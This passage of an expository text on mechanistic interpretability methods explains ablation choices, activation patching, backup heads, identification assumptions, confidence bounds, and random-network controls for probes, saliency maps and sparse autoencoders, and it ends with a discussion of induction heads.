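Between about 2016 and 2019, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of the information in activations. This catalogue cannot show what causes what. For example, an earlier layer might detect words about weapons, which could trigger a refusal by one route and also leave a trace in the activations that a probe can detect, even if no later layer uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate this problem, which they describe with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Probes test for association, while ablation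 and activation patching test the effects of interventions, usually averaged over many prompts. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt in which a user tricked it into complying.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a literal change to the activations. A network gives the same output probabilities every time it runs on the same prompt, so researchers can make the change, rerun the prompt and see what happens. It is harder to test a claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which activations would have been different.

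### What to put in the component's place

Researchers calculate an ablation effect as

average over inputs *x* of [*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*; *a* → *r*)],

where *S*(*x*) is the intact network's score on the input and *S*(*x*; *a* → *r*) is its score when they replace the component's activation *a* with a value *r*. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the effect is the loss of accuracy. The usual choices for *r* are zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on some other input.

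These choices can give very different answers. For example, a head might output 5.1 when the subject of a sentence is male and 4.9 when it is female. Suppose the model has no other source for the subject's gender and picks the right pronoun 95% of the time.

- With the average, 5.0, the later layers receive a familiar value that contains no information. The model will choose the same pronoun every time and be right on half of a balanced set, an effect of 45 points.
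- With the value from a sentence of the opposite gender, the later layers receive false information, and accuracy could fall almost to zero.
- With zero, the later layers receive something they never met in training. The model may stop producing pronouns at all, which would reveal little about gender.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, studied a language model trained to play chess. Before choosing a move, the model computes several "latent thoughts", vectors that it feeds back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning in words. When Kshirsagar replaced these vectors with a fixed vector or with random noise of similar size, the model played as many legal moves as before. Removing the vectors made the model's performance slightly worse. Replacing them with exact zeros cut the share of legal moves from 61% to 9%, and from 48% to 1% in an earlier version of the model from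 before reinforcement learning.

A researcher who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relied heavily on its latent thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that their content made no detectable difference, and that training improved the weights instead. For this model, the noise result is good evidence for the claim about content. The collapse under zeros probably reflects general damage.

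Edits to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can do hidden damage of the same kind, because the SAE's sum of features only approximates the activation. If researchers delete one feature from the sum and pass the result to the next layer, they also lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 84% when the SAE's full reconstruction replaces the activation, and 80% when researchers also delete the feature. Then only 4 of the 10 lost points are due to the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that preserves the unreconstructed part by subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation.

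### Twenty heads

Researchers can check for general damage by also ablating components chosen at random. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and researchers think 20 attention heads are responsible. They ablate these heads, and accuracy drops 30 points to 60%. They then restore the heads and ablate 20 others, chosen at random, and accuracy drops to 85%. Removing any 20 heads apparently lowers accuracy by about 5 points, so 25 of the 30 points are specific to the chosen heads.

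One random set of heads is a weak comparison, since it might contain unusually important or unimportant heads. With 99 random sets, the researchers could rank the chosen heads against them by how much damage removing each set does. If there were nothing special about the chosen heads, removing them would have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing the most damage. The random heads should also come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size. Otherwise, removing the chosen heads might do more damage just because their outputs are larger or they come earlier in the network.

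The margin of error on the 25-point effect also depends on the number of questions. It is about 4 points either way with 1,000 questions in each condition, and about 12 with 100. If the researchers picked the 20 heads because ablating them lowered the score on these same questions, the 25-point estimate will be too high, and they need to measure the effect again on new questions.

Even with a precise estimate, the researchers don't know what the heads do. If removing them also makes the model's arithmetic 25 points worse, the heads may do something general, such as finding the question in the prompt. To link the heads to one behaviour, the researchers have to show that other behaviours persist when the heads are removed.

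### Copying an activation into another run

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. A common test uses sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul handed a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The score is the model's output for "Anna" minus its output for "Paul", before it converts these outputs into probabilities. Suppose this clean prompt scores 3. In the corrupted prompt, Anna hands over the ball, so the right answer is "Paul" and the score is −3. The researchers run the corrupted prompt again, but copy one head's activation from the clean run, and the score rises to 1.2. The patching score is

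(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.7.

A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. Scores on single prompts can fall outside this range. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1 before averaging, which simplifies the statistics but can make an erratic component look better than it is. If a patch scores 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the true average is 0 and the clipped average is 0.5.

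Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether a component is necessary, while copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the right name alone. Copying one clean head into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing. If the network instead needs both heads, corrupting either one ruins the answer, while restoring only one does nothing. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommended copying in both directions. Joshi and colleagues endorse this advice because researchers often find a sufficient component and then call it *the* mechanism.

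### Parts that can replace each other

Nothing changed when Wood removed the prism, which was strong evidence that the prism had not been producing the pattern. But a head may still have been producing a behaviour even if ablating it changes nothing, because other pathways can compensate for the missing part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a "hydra effect". More generally, a behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms are each enough to produce it.

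For example, ablating head A might lower accuracy from 90% to 89%, ablating head B might do the same, and ablating both might lower it to 55%. Someone who tested one head at a time would miss a mechanism that contributes 35 points of accuracy. Testing every pair is feasible in a small network such as GPT-2 Small, an old language model that researchers often use for this purpose, which has 144 heads and so 10,296 pairs. But it has more than 10²⁴ possible sets of 20 heads, so nobody can test them all, and researchers need other evidence about which heads to remove together.

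Researchers can identify some backup components by watching the rest of the network during an ablation. If head B's output changes sharply when head A is removed, B is a candidate for the backup. But if B was already supplying the same information in the intact network, its output may not change, and only ablating both heads will reveal the overlap.

### A patch that opens an unused route

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2024 for patches that copy only a subspace of an activation, meaning a particular combination of its numbers. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the chosen combination can mix two parts. One part correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but normally stays inactive. The patch uses the signal from the first part to activate the second, which then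 changes the output.

A toy network with three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows the trick. Both *a* and *c* are 1 when the subject is male and −1 when it is female, and *b* is always 0. The network computes *c* + 2*b* and writes "he" if the result is positive and "she" if it is negative. Since *b* stays at 0, *c* alone determines the word and *a* has no effect, but changing *b* could also change the word.

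Now suppose researchers suspect that the combination *a* + *b* helps the network choose a pronoun. They copy its value from a male run into a female run and leave the difference *a* − *b* unchanged. In the female run, *a* + *b* rises from −1 to 1 while *a* − *b* stays at −1, so *a* must be 0 and *b* must be 1. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as in the male run, and the network writes "he". The patching score is a perfect 1, although *a* + *b* plays no part in how the network normally chooses a pronoun.

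Two checks would expose the problem. The first is to copy *a* and *b* in full, which gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and leaves the output at −1. A result is suspicious if copying part of an activation changes the answer but copying all of it doesn't. The second is to compare the patched values with those in ordinary runs, where *b* is never 1. In a real network, with thousands of numbers per activation, researchers often use a computer search to find the combination with the largest effect. Such a search can easily find an unused route, because any combination that changes the answer scores well.

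Researchers can still use the patch to control the output, which may be all they want. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise say that SAE features can be useful for control even when the proposed mechanism is wrong.

### When several explanations pass the same test

With large networks, the risk is often that an explanation is too easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. All of them passed the test, and some even described networks with random weights.

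Asiaee's results show that a high score in a real model can be consistent with different mechanisms. On the task with the two names, Asiaee patched sets of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, and all five sets had average patching scores between 0.959 and 0.972. The test therefore barely distinguishes a three-head mechanism from a thirteen-head one. The three heads might be the core of the mechanism and the other ten might be backups, or the ten might matter only on other kinds of sentence. Distinguishing between these possibilities would take a different experiment, such as ablating the three heads and checking whether the other ten still produce the right answer.

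Statisticians call a quantity identified when the evidence and stated assumptions allow only one answer. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by sight or weight, however carefully they measure, but a magnet can separate them. Similarly, testing more prompts makes a patching score more precise but does not rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same score.

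The assumptions that would rule out the rivals are called identification assumptions. Wood's experiment had one as well, which was that the observers did not know the prism was gone. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind the common interpretability methods. Activation patching needs three:

- The researchers have found every route that matters to the behaviour. Backup heads violate this assumption.
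- The patch opens no route that the network does not normally use. The toy network violates it.
- The score captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Claims about SAE features depend on the learned list matching the network's own units, rather than being one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and features from the larger SAE broke down into combinations of the smaller one's features. This is good evidence against treating any one list as definitive, though a feature can still be useful without being a basic unit.

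### Matching the claim to the evidence

In 2026, several groups proposed rules for keeping claims within the evidence. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are measuring, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that fit their evidence equally well. In practice, this mostly affects how researchers word their claims. After training a probe, they could write that a layer contains information about refusal. After an ablation, they could write that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. To write that they have found "the refusal mechanism", they would also have to rule out other routes to refusal.

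Lin and Liu would require a paper to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and to name the strategy that supports it. The paper would then list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what finding would count against it, and explain how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They found no such section in their audits of published papers. They acknowledge that researchers might paste in a standard paragraph, so the test is probably the most valuable requirement. For example, a paper on the two-name task could ablate the proposed heads and check whether the model still gives the same answer, rather than just assume that no backup heads exist.

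Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that an SAE feature plays a role in a mechanism. The evidence is weak if the feature is only active at the right moments, and moderate if a targeted change has the predicted effect. Stronger evidence also includes controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five separate dimensions for evaluating such claims.

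Some researchers doubt that the field needs to identify mechanisms at all. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach: choose measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal, and judge a method by whether it helps with them. This avoids long arguments about what a feature represents. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, and they point out that probes built on SAE features have failed when the data changed. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A monitoring tool that engineers test every week needs less causal explanation than a claim that a model will behave safely in untested situations.

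### Error bounds for interventions

Researchers usually look at the result of an intervention after, say, a hundred prompts, then add more, perhaps concentrating on cases where the explanation seems to fail. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this. If there is no real effect, and someone tests at the usual 5% threshold after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

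Asiaee applies a method that remains valid however often researchers look. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a number of prompts *n* fixed in advance extends

√[ln(2/δ) / 2*n*]

to either side of the average, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 5%, this is 0.030. To allow for repeated looks, the method divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, with δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²) for a stop after *n* prompts. These shares add up to δ. At 2,000 prompts, the interval widens to 0.070 on either side.

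That is rather wide, so Asiaee also uses a version based on imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit and bets that the scores will depart from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rejects any value for which the money reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, and the interval shrinks to about 0.005 on either side. For the set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish an average patching score of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

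Researchers who scan many components also need to correct for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about 7 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would look important by chance even if none of them were. Dividing the 5% by 144 prevents this but widens each confidence interval.

The result also depends on which interventions the researchers average over. In another experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped some of those units' activations between images, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Whether the simplified network is faithful therefore depends on how severe a disturbance the speaker has in mind.

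Asiaee says that the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification. The misleading patch in the toy network would score 1 on every prompt, so its interval would be extremely narrow even though the explanation is wrong.

### A network and a test tube

Benveniste's critics could not run anything like an ablation. Nobody knew what the supposed pattern in the water was, so nobody could remove it and leave everything else in place. They could only compare whole tubes. They also could not test the same cells both with and without the high dilution, because a basophil changes when it releases its granules.

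A neural network has neither limitation. Researchers who have its weights can read every activation, change any of them, and run the same input with and without the change while keeping everything else identical. Ablating each head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs, which a single modern graphics processor can finish in minutes. So when a paper proposes a mechanism in an open model without a causal test, the test was usually possible, and a reader can fairly ask why nobody ran it.

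One good reason to limit interventions is their cost. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interventions require many experiments and often people to judge the outputs. Running a large model is far more expensive than running GPT-2 Small, and each run may take hours if the behaviour is a long piece of work rather than a single word. Researchers can save money by using cheaper methods to choose a few candidates and intervening only on those.

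Ablating a component is worthwhile even though the test might not settle what the component does, because even an ambiguous result usually rules something out. If the ablation has no effect, a backup may have taken over, and if it has a large effect, it may have damaged the model generally. Researchers can run several different tests to check these explanations, which make different predictions. General damage should also appear when they remove random heads and when they test the model on unrelated tasks. If there is a backup, removing both parts should reveal it.

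Closed models are offered as a service without their weights being released, so outsiders can send text and read the reply but cannot see or change an activation. They can still intervene on the input by varying the prompt. They can also look for the same mechanism in an open model, but what they find there may not hold for the closed one. Outsiders therefore have no direct test of a proposed mechanism in a closed model unless the developer runs the experiment or gives them access to the model's internals, as Blondlot let Wood into his laboratory.

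## Findings that also appear in networks that have learned nothing

A laboratory that tests a high dilution also needs to test plain water that has been diluted and shaken in the same way. If both lower the count of red cells equally, there is no reason to credit the antibody. Interpretability researchers can run a similar control by repeating their analysis on a network that has the same layers and inputs but random weights, so it has learned nothing. If the analysis produces an equally impressive finding there, the finding is poor evidence of anything the trained network learned.

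### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain researchers have a famous control of this kind. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a magnetic resonance scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

The scanner recorded a signal related to blood oxygen in 8,064 small blocks of tissue, called voxels. For each voxel, a statistical test compared the signal while the photographs were shown with the signal during rest. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, 16 voxels appeared to respond to the photographs, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

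The error was to judge each of the 8,064 tests as if it were the only one. At that threshold, about 8 voxels should pass by chance. The salmon had twice as many, but neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives come in clumps, and one extra clump could easily explain the difference. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

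The correction was already available in all the major software packages, but many researchers didn't use it. In the full article that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 67 of them, about a quarter, reported uncorrected results. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

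### A random language model reads film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, reports a similar test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted the principal components, which are the combinations of activations that vary most from sentence to sentence. Some of these components correlated with the labels at *p* < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance.

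The correlations are the easy case. They result from the salmon's error, and a correction for the number of tests removes them.

The probe's accuracy is harder to deal with. A random network has learned nothing about films, but its activations still depend on the words. Every "awful" enters the network as the same list of random numbers. If we ignore what the layers do to these lists, the average activation for a sentence of *n* words is

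*h* = (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*) / *n*,

where *eᵢ* is the list for word *i*. A probe computes *w·h*, which equals the average of *w·eᵢ* over the words. In effect, training the probe gives each word a score, and it can learn from the labels that "awful" deserves a low one. The random layers scramble the lists but don't destroy all of this information. So the probe really does beat chance, and neither more data nor a stricter threshold will make the effect go away. The mistake would be to credit the network with an ability that came from the words and the labels.

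### Testing against a hundred random networks

To deal with the hard case, researchers need to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that works for any method with a numerical score. The researchers apply the method to the trained network, then to *B* copies with random weights, and calculate

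*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test ranks the trained network among random ones, as with the 99 random sets of attention heads, and the 1 added to both numbers counts the trained network itself. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

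The authors tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None of the layers did significantly better than the random networks, although the later ones tended to come out further ahead.
- **Word classes.** Probes had to tell nouns from verbs and so on. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common class.
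- **Places.** Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an *R²* of about 0.45, meaning that the probe accounted for 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

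The sentiment result shows only that this probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it. The authors suggest trying a task that can't be solved from the individual words alone. One such task could use pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order and have opposite meanings.

The 25 standard deviations for places can also make the trained layers' contribution look larger than it is. They are standard deviations of the random networks' scores, so if those networks all score nearly the same, even a tiny improvement will be many standard deviations. The gain in *R²* is a better measure of how much the trained layers contribute.

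The choice of what to randomise also matters. The places test kept the trained embeddings, so it measured what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training as a whole makes a difference. Researchers could also shuffle the labels, but that only tests whether the probe beats chance, which a probe on the random BERT had already done.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

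Interpretability researchers started using this control systematically with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If a network labels a picture "junco", a kind of small bird, a good map should highlight the bird. People had often judged the maps by whether they looked sensible.

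The team replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed practically the same even after all the learned weights were gone. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no learning. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "junco" whether or not the network used that outline.

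Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, for example, the bird was still visible after randomisation. The signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer agreed with the original ones, but this change could not be seen from the shape alone.

In a further test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no relation between digits and labels.

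*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, any reasonable map will highlight that object. When the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This is a good reason not to reject the method for every purpose, but it doesn't justify the maps in the original tests, which were the same with and without learning.

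### Sparse autoencoders on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. For some versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without keeping the trained embeddings. Another version was Pythia before its first training step.

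They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from texts in which it was active. The same model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

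For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. Training made more of a difference in the smallest models. The scoring method was able to give low scores. When the team gave the trained model new random numbers for each occurrence of a token, so that "small", for example, was represented differently each time, the score dropped to about chance.

Llama's description of one feature from a random version of the 6.9-billion-weight model included "Adjectives describing size", but the feature was active on the word "small" in all three top examples. A feature that detects a single word is easy to describe and score, and a random network has many of them.

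Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of why this structure survives. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture of a few active items from a long list, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *D* contains the items' directions and nearly all the numbers in *z* are zero. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed, but the same few items are active, so the SAE can find structure that was already in the text. Real layers do more than multiply, and the team's experiments suggest that random networks may even make the structure sparser. The team leaves open whether this effect or the preservation of existing structure matters more.

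The team did find a measure on which training made a clear difference. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *i*. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. Some features of the trained model were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

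The paper first appeared as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its newer title makes a narrower claim, which the evidence supports better. The paper states that it does not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The team trained SAEs in which one of these parts stayed frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but the cosine similarity between each direction and its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or higher. (It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

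They compared the SAEs on four measures:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.
- Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict, from a feature's description, which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing is how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story.
- Causal editing tests whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone. After an edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but should still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the others.

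The paper reports that the frozen version that came closest on each measure scored 0.79 against the fully trained SAE's 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives the scores behind three of these comparisons, for one type of SAE on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
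|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. Causal editing scores should be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the one with frozen directions only 0.05.

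The soft-frozen version did best, but a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a learned part of 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score only to 0.64.

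Full training also did better in repeated runs than in the headline figures. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing, even though each comparison used only three runs.

Still, if an SAE that has to stay near random directions scores 0.87 for interpretability, a score of 0.90 can't establish that the features are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out in their survey that randomising the SAE and randomising the language model test different sources of apparent interpretability.

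The team also ran the opposite control, testing SAEs on artificial activations made by mixing 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an SAE can reproduce activations rather well and still miss most of the features that make them up.

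### Causal tests need the control too

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions don't always make random networks unnecessary. They studied tests of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In these tests, researchers first learn a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then copy in values from another input, much as in activation patching, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

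Language models with random weights passed this test 100% of the time on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They passed because a map between network and algorithm that can be any complicated function can be trained to make almost any network behave like almost any algorithm, which is provable under fairly weak assumptions. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but then the test depends on the assumption that the network stores its information linearly. As training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may itself be evidence of learning.

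### Findings that pass

Some findings survive the comparison. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves. They asked whether a network's activations contain the separate terms of its equation. For each equation, their controls were five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations.

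The networks trained on other equations are an especially good control because they have learned something, but not the equation in question. The Clamart laboratory used an anti-IgG antibody for comparison in much the same way. Shuffling the data is a poor control here, because the quantities vary smoothly in space and time and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Every quantity the team tried easily passed the shuffling test.

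After its first results, the team wrote down five predictions for three new equations, and all five were correct. For the diffusion term in a Burgers equation, a probe reached an *R²* of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the control networks. Removing an SAE feature that matched a quantity changed the solution mostly where that quantity was large. In the last layer this is true by construction, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so only edits to earlier layers are informative. Networks that had failed to solve their equation lacked this structure.

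Researchers can rarely make such sharp predictions about what a language model must represent, but they can still check its features one by one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, took SAE features that closely matched a known direction and tested them by ablation and by steering, which means adding the feature to the activations. Of these features, 9% were causally inert in a well-trained SAE, and up to 77% were in a degraded one. The inert features had the right direction but were never active when they should have been.

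### What a failed control shows

If random networks score as well as the trained one, the artefact rate is close to 1, and by Bayes' rule the score should barely change our belief that the trained network learned the skill. It shouldn't lower that belief, because a network that had learned the skill would also have scored well.

A control that gives the same result is more damaging to Benveniste's claim than to a claim about a trained network. His two tubes of water are supposed to differ only in whether antibody was once present, so if they act alike, its earlier presence made no detectable difference. A trained and a random network, however, differ in nearly every weight and can reach the same score in different ways. A probe might rely on single words in the random BERT and on something closer to the reviewer's opinion in the trained one. Researchers need a harder task or an intervention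 to find out.

It also matters whether the control reproduces the finding itself or only its score. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map of the same bird with and without the learned weights, so the map could not have explained what the network had learned. The SAEs on random Pythia models had scores similar to those on trained models but found different features, many of which detected single words. The score is therefore not good evidence of learning, but a particular feature in the trained model may still be part of how the model works.

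## Two claims about language models before and after causal tests

In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one simple kind of attention head might account for most of what language models learn from their prompts, but the team had ablated these heads only in small models. In 2025, another Anthropic researcher reported that language models can sometimes detect when someone has changed their activations. The researcher did not know how the detection worked. Other groups have since run many of the missing experiments.

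### How an induction head continues a pattern

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will probably write "late". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to the text while its weights stay the same. Some also use the term more broadly, to mean that models predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones because they have more context to draw on.

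An induction head continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "leys" also holds the information that "urs" came just before it. When "urs" comes up again, the induction head, which is in a later layer, gives most of its attention weight to that position and raises the probability of "leys". For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier, B becomes more likely after the next A.

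Since the rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, researchers can find induction heads using random tokens. They give the model a random sequence twice in a row and pick out the heads that, at each token in the second copy, attend to the token that followed it in the first copy and make the model more likely to predict that token next.

### What the 2022 evidence covered

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 50th token minus its loss on the 500th. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. In models with two or more layers, the difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns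 the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (*e*⁰·⁴) the probability it assigns the correct 50th token. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never improved much on this measure.

The matching timing is only a correlation. As the team pointed out, a model might learn at that stage to combine heads from different layers in general, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. So the team also changed the architecture to let a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it sooner.

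The best evidence came from ablation. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. Most language models also contain MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks that process each position separately. In small models with MLPs, ablation clearly showed that induction heads contributed to in-context learning, but the team considered the evidence that they produced most of it only suggestive, because heads and MLPs can produce an effect jointly.

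For full-size models, Olsson and colleagues proposed a definite mechanism but had not tested it with ablations. Their evidence was the timing, the resemblance to small models, and examples such as an induction head that also matched words across English, French and German. They described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect" and rated each argument separately for small and large models.

### Removing two kinds of head separately

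By 2024, two groups had found a rival candidate, function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then copy the average into a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal the task. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head's output must contain information about the task.

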